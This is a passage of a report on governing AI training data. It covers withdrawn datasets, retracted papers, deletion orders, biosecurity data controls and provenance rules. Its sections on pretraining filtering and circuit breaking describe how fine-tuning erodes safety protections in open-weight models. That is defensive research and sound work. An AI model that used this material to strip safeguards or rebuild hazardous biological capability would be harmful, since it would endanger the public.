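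Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would negotiate for all creators at once and divide the money according to what each contributed. They assume the intermediary knows those contributions, and acknowledge that this leaves out real information problems. No current method could measure what each of millions of authors contributed to a large language model. A real intermediary would probably need a cruder method, such as a flat rate per work, which would again give the most original creators less than their share.

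Jia and colleagues warn that if creators get nothing, they will eventually stop producing the data that future models need. The best evidence for this would be a fall in output after a flat-fee deal, but there is no such evidence yet. Dai and colleagues point to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which lost much of its traffic after ChatGPT appeared. But the site never paid its contributors, who seem to have left because people began to ask a chatbot their questions instead. A share of the licence fees would probably not have brought those questions back.

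## Can a dataset be withdrawn once it has spread?

The owner of a dataset can stop selling it or take it off the web, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. A long useful life is then a drawback, because some datasets prove illegal or wrong only after thousands of people have downloaded them. A company can shut down a faulty model on its own servers within a day, but to withdraw a public dataset completely, someone would have to reach every copy, including the parts built into new datasets, and every model trained on it.

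### Two datasets that disappeared in 2019

Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 for training face-recognition software. It held about ten million web photographs of 100,000 people, many of whom were not celebrities. Microsoft had not asked the people in them for consent. DukeMTMC was a dataset for tracking people from one camera to the next. As *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts, its footage came from eight surveillance cameras on the Duke University campus, and the people in it had not consented either. The researchers Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace drew attention to both datasets, the Financial Times reported on them, and their creators took them down between April and June 2019.

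Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced what researchers did after the withdrawals. They used an academic search engine to list the papers that cited the articles introducing each dataset. Researchers who work with a dataset derived from DukeMTMC may cite only the newer one, so the study also included papers that cited popular derived datasets. This gave about 1,400 papers for each of the two withdrawn datasets. Peng read a fifth of them and noted which data each paper had used. With a sample for a third face dataset, which had not been withdrawn, the study covered 946 papers.

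| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Datasets derived from it | 72 | 17 |
| Models already trained on it | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Scaling up from the sample gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in a single year. The true number is probably higher, because Peng and colleagues could not find every derived dataset and did not look at use outside published research. But some researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawal, so the count may overstate how many ignored it. The team's blog post on the same research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and were published after the takedown.

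Nearly all the continued use of DukeMTMC came through copies that its creators did not control. Of the 73 uses, 63 were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for recognising the same person across cameras. Its makers could apparently generate it automatically from the original's annotations, at far lower cost than filming and labelling new video. It was still available for download after Duke's own page had gone.

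After MS-Celeb-1M was officially withdrawn, its influence persisted most often through trained models. Peng and colleagues found 20 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that still offered models trained on the photographs. Someone who downloads such a model gets a working face recogniser without handling the dataset. In this case the models outlasted the official dataset, the reverse of the usual picture of lasting data and disposable models.

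The takedown of the website also removed Microsoft's licence, which had allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution. Of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues identified, only three repeated the non-commercial restriction, nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) argues that creators cannot enforce a research-only rule once other people hold the data.

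### Does use fade with time?

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly removed: MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, ImageNet, Tiny Images, the face collection MegaFace, and HRT Transgender, a set of links to YouTube videos of people undergoing hormone therapy. Three of the six disappeared from their websites without explanation. Only the creators of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it, and the paper found that MegaFace, Tiny Images and DukeMTMC were also still circulating widely.

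Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) later found a much lower count when they searched GitHub for software projects that still used withdrawn datasets in December 2022, as reported in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*. The table lists some of their counts alongside the explanations that Luccioni and colleagues recorded.

| Dataset | What its creators told the public | Projects still using it |
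|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Nothing on the website; Microsoft told a newspaper that the research challenge was over | 4 |
| DukeMTMC | Nothing on the website; an apology in the student newspaper | 2 |
| MegaFace | Its goals had been met and upkeep was a burden | 8 |
| Tiny Images | It contained offensive material and people should delete it | 2 |

Chen and colleagues found four projects using MS-Celeb-1M, compared with the 21 Peng and colleagues had found, and concluded that use of withdrawn data was decreasing. But Peng and colleagues counted repositories offering models trained on the photographs, while Chen and colleagues counted machine-learning systems that used the dataset, which they found by searching Google for its name and "GitHub". That search could miss a program that downloads a face recogniser already trained on the photographs, because the program may never mention MS-Celeb-1M.

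Another of their figures is easier to interpret. Of 116 popular image-software projects that stated which data they used, six (about 5%) used a withdrawn dataset. That is consistent with a real decline, but it doesn't show that withdrawal caused it. Researchers released much larger face datasets in 2021, and many users would probably have switched to those even if Microsoft had left MS-Celeb-1M online. The table also doesn't settle whether a clear notice helps. Tiny Images had the clearest notice and a low count, but DukeMTMC also had a low count with no notice on its website.

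Tiny Images also shows how hard it is to decide what a withdrawal should cover. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that its creators took down the collection of 79 million thumbnails in 2020 after critics found racist and sexist labels, including a racial slur attached to nearly 2,000 images. They said the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove all the offensive ones. CIFAR-10, which many of the data valuation experiments use, is a subset of Tiny Images and remains in general use. Its makers paid people to check the labels, which cover ten harmless categories such as frogs and lorries, so the reasons for withdrawing the parent collection hardly apply to it. Luccioni and colleagues complain that nobody systematically reviews the related datasets when one is withdrawn.

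### Retracted papers in a training corpus

Scientific journals have a more orderly way to withdraw papers. They publish retraction notices, which are collected in the Retraction Watch database, now distributed by the publishing organisation Crossref. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether these notices reach the text that models learn from. He searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers in the open training corpus Dolma, for the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022.

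The search found 12,651 matches. Of 150 that were checked, 145 were correct, which puts the true number at about 12,200, or nearly a third of the retracted papers. The share was 48% in health and biology. For 115 of the 145 confirmed papers, or 79%, the corpus contained no mention of the retraction.

The collection contains about 40 million papers, so retracted work makes up roughly 0.03% of it and probably has almost no effect on a model's general ability. The risk is greater for narrow questions, such as whether a particular drug helps with a rare disease, where one retracted trial might be a large part of the evidence. Not all retracted papers are false. The notices cite errors or unreliable results in 27% of the matches, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%, and a plagiarised paper may still be accurate.

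Gracia tested models on mistakes in European Union law that the EU had later corrected, but did not test whether they repeat the claims of retracted papers. He asked five models 59 questions whose answers depend on the correction. When a model committed to one version, it gave the uncorrected one 45% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The models picked the corrected passage 53% of the time when shown both versions without labels. When each passage was dated and the correction was marked, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99% of the time.

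So a label can work when it is in the model's input. Whether labels in the training text would help is untested. In a further experiment, a model trained on legal text containing these errors was no more inclined towards them than the model it was built from, so the wrong answers may have had another source. Claude made nearly all the judgements in the study, with little human checking, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. The count of retracted papers is more reliable, because anyone can repeat the title search.

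Corpus builders could fix most of this in their next release by matching their papers against the retraction database. No comparable list exists for withdrawn datasets. Luccioni and colleagues propose a central one, with a permanent identifier and a written report for each dataset.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a collection of image links from the German nonprofit LAION, is the largest dataset that its creators have withdrawn and then replaced. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included links to child sexual abuse material. Without viewing the images himself, he compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images and checked others that software rated as similar. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline the day before the report came out.

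Some researchers had warned about LAION's methods much earlier. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of the smaller LAION-400M, found pornographic and misogynistic material but argued against retraction, partly because outsiders had so little access to datasets of this size. Companies kept theirs private, and closing the public one would leave the underlying problems in place. The argument has some force, since Thiel could check LAION-5B only because it was public, and outsiders could not check companies' private image collections the same way. But it cannot justify leaving links to abuse images online, and LAION could have given auditors access without publishing the list to everyone.

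In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. Working with child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada that hold lists of known abuse images, it had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. That was about one link in 2.5 million, leaving about 5.5 billion. The new version did practically everything the old one did, so users had little reason to look for a copy of the original. But they had been without an official version for eight months.

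LAION-5B was an index of links, so anyone who had trained a model on it had already downloaded the pictures from the websites that hosted them. LAION urged them to remove the same material from their copies but could not check whether they did. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, which gives holders a stronger reason to comply than an apology in a student newspaper would.

*DataComp*, a research project, built its CommonPool collection from Common Crawl, as LAION had, and its curators acknowledge that the two overlap substantially, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). People have downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Taking LAION-5B offline therefore left much of its ordinary content, including photographs of people who never agreed to appear in it, available elsewhere, though this doesn't show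 that CommonPool contained any of the illegal images.

Models trained on the dataset were harder to deal with. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on part of LAION-5B, and its weights were public. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on it unless the models had added safeguards. Runway, which hosted the weights on Hugging Face, removed them in August 2024, but copies that other users had saved remained online. The abuse images may have contributed little to the model's abilities. Thiel noted that a generator can combine what it learns about children from ordinary pictures with what it learns from adult pornography, so deleting the illegal images would not remove that ability.

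### Orders to delete data and models

A court or regulator can force a company to comply with a dataset's withdrawal, while the dataset's creator can only ask. Legal remedies differ mainly in whether they also cover models trained on the data.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest, by making companies delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms built from users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose cameras had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, accepted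 a similar order in 2023.

These companies agreed to the orders, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power extends. The models were also small and single-purpose. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said it had already released a face-recognition model that used none of the customers' photos, so deletion probably cost it little. Deleting a leading language model such as GPT-5, which cost OpenAI an estimated $5 billion to develop, would be far more expensive.

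The authors' settlement with Anthropic involves much more money but has narrower requirements. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them within 30 days of the final judgment, except for anything it has to keep as evidence. The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any model. The judge had ruled that the training itself was fair use, which left the authors little legal basis for a claim on the weights. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

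In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times asked for the destruction of every model and training set that includes its articles. Under American copyright law, a court may order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment, but does not have to. The suit was still open in spring 2026, when a tally that Jurcys and Fenwick cite counted 97 American copyright suits against AI companies.

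| Case | Deletion of data | Deletion of models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Everalbum | Required | Required | Final order, 2021 |
| FTC and WW International | Required | Required | Settled, 2022 |
| FTC and Rite Aid | Required | Required | Settled, 2023 |
| Authors and Anthropic | Required for pirated books | Not required | Preliminary court approval, September 2025 |
| New York Times and OpenAI | Requested | Requested | No judgment by spring 2026 |

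Whether a court could grant the Times's request for the models depends partly on whether weights count as a copy of the text. Two European courts disagreed about this in November 2025. The High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights do not store them. A week later, a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised, because a simple request could make the models reproduce them. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can memorise a famous song almost word for word and keep nothing recognisable of most photographs. A judge who followed both might order a developer to deal with the memorised passages and leave the rest of the model alone.

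OpenAI has already replaced the models that the Times complained about in 2023, so an order covering only those models would change almost nothing. Covering the training sets would affect every later model that OpenAI trains on them.

### When a recall can work

A dataset is harder to withdraw when more people hold it. If each holder has a 1% chance of posting a withdrawn dataset publicly, the chance that nobody posts it is about 90% with 10 holders and under 1% with 500. Real holders don't act independently, but this helps explain why MS-Celeb-1M reappeared so quickly. The lead researcher behind HRT Transgender told a reporter that he had never shared the dataset commercially and had stopped giving anyone access three years earlier. Luccioni and colleagues do not list it among the datasets still in wide circulation, although the evidence that few people had it is mostly his own account.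 Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records is an easier case, because a court that found a privacy violation would have only one known buyer to deal with.

Keeping a dataset on one well-run site also helps, provided that the site keeps a record of the dataset after removing the data. Longjohn and colleagues recommend that the site keep the dataset's page, with its original description and a report on why the creators withdrew it. The catalogue Papers with Code did this for Tiny Images, with a warning above the description that nobody should use the dataset. Microsoft removed everything, which left people to guess. One student wrote on Reddit that every paper in their thesis field used DukeMTMC, and asked whether anyone had a copy.

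A withdrawal notice can have some effect even if no law enforces it. Peng and colleagues suggest that conferences require authors to check whether a dataset has been retracted and to justify using it. Academic researchers need to publish, so a conference can discourage them from ignoring a withdrawal. Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so a conference rule would hardly affect them unless the law also required disclosure.

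Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy its pirated books, but the settlement doesn't bind the pirate libraries or other developers who downloaded the same files. The duty on LAION-5B's users was broader because criminal law applies to everyone who holds abuse images, but no authority has a list of who downloaded the images.

A good replacement reduces the need for enforcement. In 2019, ImageNet's curators removed over 600,000 pictures from potentially offensive categories of people, and researchers kept using the rest. Re-LAION-5B was nearly as complete as LAION-5B. DukeMTMC's creators offered no replacement, and researchers turned to derived versions of the dataset. A dataset is much harder to replace when the objectionable part is also the useful part, as with a face dataset whose subjects never consented.

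Even a recall that reaches every copy of a dataset takes time to affect the models in use, because a developer can keep selling models trained on the data until it retires them. At Anthropic, that has recently taken one to two years.

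## How can datasets with dangerous content be controlled?

Most proposals for controlling dangerous data try to stop it from spreading, because a slow recall is much less tolerable for data that could help somebody build a weapon than for a set of mislabelled thumbnails. Biology is the main case. AI models for biology learn from genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, much as language models learn from text. What they learn about viruses can help researchers design vaccines, but some of it could also help somebody make a virus more harmful. Biologists call such knowledge dual-use.

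### Why the data may matter more than the model

Developers protect a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs that block such requests, and monitoring how customers use it. They have to build and test these safeguards again for each new model, and people who download a model's weights can remove many of them. Specialised biological models have even less protection. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they cannot recognise a user's intentions or refuse a request, so most of their protection has to come from outside controls.

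A dangerous dataset has no such expiry date, and it becomes cheaper to exploit as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Suppose that turning some dataset into a dangerous model would take $10 million of computing today, and that biological models improved at the same rate. The cost would fall to about $100,000 in five years and about $1,000 in ten, even if chips got no cheaper. A government could monitor the few organisations able to spend $10 million, but not everyone with $1,000. If the dataset had never got out, those people would not have the data to train the model.

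*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this case for controlling data when a laboratory creates it, or at the latest before its first release. It notes that most work on AI safety deals with training, weights or outputs, and that computing and code are now easy to get while biological data still takes money and expertise to produce. The argument holds only if the data isn't already public, a model can't acquire the ability without it, other people can't easily produce it, and it stays useful. There is some reason to doubt each of these conditions.

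Much of the data is already public. Researchers have shared virus sequences for decades, and nobody can recall the copies, just as copies of the image datasets MS-Celeb-1M and LAION-5B kept circulating after the originals were withdrawn. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore apply their rules only to newly created data. These rules can make a difference only if future data is considerably more useful for doing harm than what anyone can already download. There is some reason to expect this, since laboratories are measuring viruses in ever greater detail, but the size of the difference is unknown. Restricting one file also achieves little if another holds nearly the same content, so it makes more sense to restrict a whole type of data.

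A model might also infer information that its developers left out of the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs sequences from human viruses to predict or generate such sequences, and that measurements of the sequences' functions add a lot more. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a variant survives and reproduces) from sequences alone, and that their scheme would need revising if large models generalise well enough from ordinary data. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, add that large collections of genomes may contribute to advanced abilities even when they include no regulated organisms.

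General-purpose models add to this doubt. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. That same month Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested whether language models could predict the next building block of little-studied proteins. The latest Claude models could, but GPT-6.2 showed no sign of it. These results suggest that a model can become useful for protein design without large-scale training on protein sequences. But they are weak evidence about viruses, because specialised models helped OpenAI's models supply sequences and choose candidates, and because making a protein bind to a chosen target is much simpler than predicting how a whole virus will behave.

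How easily others could produce the data depends on its type. Sequencing a genome is now cheap and routine, but finding out what a genetic change does takes trained people and a suitable laboratory, and determining a protein's structure by experiment is expensive. AI models such as AlphaFold are narrowing this gap by predicting structures from sequences, so Bloomfield and colleagues count predicted structures among the data to restrict.

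Some dangerous data will go out of date. Viruses evolve and people's immunity to them changes, so some measurements no longer describe current conditions. A model may still learn general patterns from outdated measurements, as it does from old web text.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers can decline to train on hazardous data even when it is public. The best-known example is Evo 2, an openly released model described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, taken from all the major branches of life. Its makers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people and other animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins and also found that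 it did worse on tests involving viruses. It is uncertain how much of Evo 2's weakness came from the exclusion, because there is no version trained on everything to compare it with.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models trained with and without text relevant to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training text. In a gentler version, a small classifier read the flagged documents from the last and most specialised part of training and let nearly half of them through. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

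To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but indicate whether a model has knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A model could score 46% without any knowledge of the subject by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, while their general knowledge and reading comprehension matched the unfiltered model's.

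They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that its internal processing of hazardous material becomes scrambled.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model | Slightly less still |
| Questions without visible alternatives | About chance | Slightly above filtering |
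| After further training on unrelated text | Protection unchanged | Protection soon lost |
| After further training on related biology | Substantial protection for up to 10,000 steps | Lost more than ten times sooner |
| Answer supplied in the model's input | Model used it | Model mostly failed to use it |

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, is not a large amount of training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. The result is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. They expect good data to be scarcer than the ability to run more training. Even the fairly harmless dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests. If they are right, an attacker's main difficulty would be getting hold of a dataset, which supports the argument from durability.

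Filtering also did nothing to stop a model from using hazardous information it found through, for example, a web search. A developer that keeps its weights private could therefore connect a database of sensitive material for trusted users only. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing deliberately false biology into the training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test, perhaps because text that resembled biology taught them how such questions work. No combination of defences they tried withstood every attack.

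Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without knowing rare facts, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents. Their models were weaker than other open models of similar size and were not trained as chatbots or agents, so it is unclear whether a much more capable model could reconstruct the missing knowledge by reasoning from ordinary textbooks.

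In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied models trained only on biological data. They found that leaving out viral proteins weakened the models on viruses and largely spared their other abilities, but that the protection did not last once somebody had the omitted data. This matters because developers sometimes cite filtering to justify publishing their weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body that took part in both filtering studies. A filter on an open model therefore protects only as long as access to the omitted data is restricted. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that releasing models openly would be less worrying if such data were hard to get.

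### Grading data by hazard

Developers who filter training data have had to decide for themselves what counts as hazardous. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, complained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses real risks. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting on the dangers of genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues turned the idea into a framework of five Biosecurity Data Levels. Axios reported that the researchers had endorsed this specific framework, but they had endorsed only the general idea.

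| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of downloads |
| 2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they can infect | Users with a confirmed identity |
| 3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approved uses only, in a secure environment |
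| 4 | Data on variants with pandemic potential that are more dangerous than the natural virus | Users screened in advance, in a secure environment |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to the data, run them on locked-down computers, and take away only results that a reviewer has checked. Several countries already study health records this way. The approach reduces the number of copies, and so the chance that one leaks.

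But a single site is also a more tempting target. This approach is also unproven for large-scale AI training, which needs far more computing than health research does. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous material would have to stay inside the environment too, since releasing a model can release much of its dataset's value. Bloomfield and colleagues propose barring the export of such weights. They also suggest adding decoy records that alert the owner when opened and hidden marks that would help trace a leaked copy, though such marks are hard to preserve through editing and laboratory work.

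Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the scheme in the United States. The board would publish classification rules, and scientists would classify their data before collecting it, with a guaranteed deadline for review and a right of appeal. The rules would cover private companies, unlike many American research policies, which bind only institutions that accept federal money. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), stresses that the restrictions should stay narrow and that governments should keep reassessing them.

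Other proposals grade AI tools and chatbot answers by risk. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Washington nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls for stricter checks on users of riskier biological models. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots, sorts biological questions into groups by sensitivity. It recommends removing the most sensitive content from pretraining and opening a less sensitive group to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them. All of these schemes need a way to verify that users are genuine scientists. *BioTIER* notes that such systems exist in neighbouring fields but that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity.

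### American limits on genomic transfers

The United States already has legally binding limits on sharing human genomic data, though it adopted them for reasons other than controlling dangerous content. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars or restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six countries, including China and Russia, and to people and companies tied to them. The rule covers genomic data on more than 100 people, even if their names are removed. The same month, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in those countries.

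The government's main worry was that a hostile state could use the data to track or blackmail Americans, or to gain an advantage in biotechnology. The rule therefore covers human data and expressly excludes pathogen data found in human samples, so it does almost nothing to keep virus data out of dangerous hands. It is more useful as a precedent. It sets a threshold by quantity, which suits AI because training usually takes a lot of data. Bloomfield and colleagues want the Pathogen Data Board to specify quantities as well. The rule also has the usual gaps, since it exempts data that is already lawfully public and relies partly on sellers making buyers in other countries promise not to pass the data on.

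### What the restrictions cost

Data controls are likely to slow some medical research. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the committees through which the NIH grants access to people's genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Leaving data out of training has a drawback too, since a genome model that is weak on human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines.

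Delay would matter most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, praises the framework but asks how it would have worked in the early days of the outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but the most urgent data can arrive before anyone knows whether an outbreak is significant. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine makers began work within days, when there were still only dozens of confirmed cases. Under the framework, the genome alone would probably fall into level 1, where automatic registration might take researchers only minutes. Laboratory measurements of the virus's traits would rank higher and could take much longer to clear.

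Access would also be unequal. Trump and colleagues, writing about early access to powerful biological models, warn that a narrow definition of a trusted user would favour institutions with prestige, government connections and cloud-computing contracts. They want access to reach public-health laboratories and scientists in the regions where outbreaks are likely to do the most harm. Restricted datasets raise the same problem because a small laboratory may have no secure computing centre or staff to handle the paperwork. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay for a shared centre.

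Hazardous data is harder to define in advance than the levels suggest. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which they consider too vague. Yet each of their own restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something dangerous. They call the levels a set of hypotheses and expect the board to replace the phrase with objective criteria. This would require experiments that train models with and without each type of data, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and few such experiments exist. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier disagreed with their keyword list about nearly half of the flagged documents, which suggests that the choice of criteria can greatly change which data is restricted.

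More precise rules create another problem, because a list of restricted data also shows malicious readers what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the text that the filters had removed. The danger probably depends on the level of detail. Governments have published lists of dangerous pathogens for decades, so a rule that names broad categories reveals little. A public register that described individual restricted datasets and named the laboratories holding them would reveal much more. But scientists need detailed rules to apply them consistently. One compromise would be to publish the categories and let researchers check particular cases in private.

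### Where governments and laboratories stood in late 2026

Governments have done more to control other stages of AI development than to control the data itself. A White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary channel for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order concerns cybersecurity, and Benjamin Trump and colleagues argue that 30 days is a poor measure of readiness in biology, where assessing a model may take months. The administration's Genesis Mission also aims to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets, which makes deciding what those datasets should contain more urgent.

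Much of the policy effort has gone into screening orders for synthetic DNA, a step where a digital design becomes physical material. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argued that safeguards on commercial models are insufficient because people can run and modify open models without company oversight. It called for adaptive screening of DNA suppliers but warned that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional checks. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new American policy applies only to federally funded science, and Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements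 could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. A rule about data has less influence abroad, since a foreign archive doesn't need American customers to put a file online.

AI companies have mostly chosen to control who uses their models. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme offers its life-science models to approved developers and government partners who work on biodefence and public health. Several leading companies have also said that they filter harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Without such details, outsiders can learn little about the filtering. Tu's experiment, for example, is good evidence that Anthropic trained its latest models on many protein sequences, but the main test used bacterial proteins, so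 it cannot show whether the company left out viral ones.

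## What do data provenance rules require?

A developer must know which data it holds to filter, restrict or delete a dataset, and outsiders cannot check the result without seeing a record of what the developer used. This record is called provenance. Laws in the European Union and California now require AI companies to publish part of it.

### What a record holds

A full provenance record gives a dataset's original source, creators, licence and collection dates, the changes people or programs have made to it, and the older datasets it draws on. Suppose a developer in 2030 finds a file of 10,000 medical questions with answers. The collection dates show whether the answers predate a change in treatment, and the licence shows whether the developer may sell a model trained on them. The list of older datasets shows whether any questions came from one that its makers have since withdrawn.

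By 2030 the company that made the file may have closed, and it will almost certainly have retired the model it made the file for. So the record has to stay with the data, and every new holder has to pass it on. If each repackaging preserves the source and licence for 80% of the entries that still have them, only about a third of the original entries will have them after five rounds.

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, measured how much provenance information has already been lost. Their group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the licence information on three websites.

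| Website | Datasets with no licence shown | Datasets shown as open to commercial use | Of those, datasets whose licence forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 519 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 462 | 122 |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 351 | 7 |

The auditors found a licence in most cases where a website showed none, which cut the share without a licence to about 30%. They think the wrong entries arose mainly because people mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. The last column reflects the auditors' judgement that OpenAI's terms, which bar people from using its models' output to build competing models, amount to a ban on commercial use. It is disputed whether the terms bind someone who only downloaded the text.

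The same group later audited websites' restrictions on crawlers, and in December 2024 it published an audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source material in widely used datasets carried non-commercial terms. Evidently, people who build new datasets from old material tend not to carry over its restrictions.

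As a remedy, Mahari and colleagues propose a "Data Provenance Card", which works like a bibliography. A program generates the cards and joins them when a developer merges two datasets.

### What the European Union requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including an open one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training, and the detail required depends on where the data came from.

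| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Private data from others, such as brokers | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
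| Users' data | Which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it if they are on the market, and information about any others |

Providers also choose one of three size bands for each kind of material. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. They don't have to publish the proportions in which they mixed the data.

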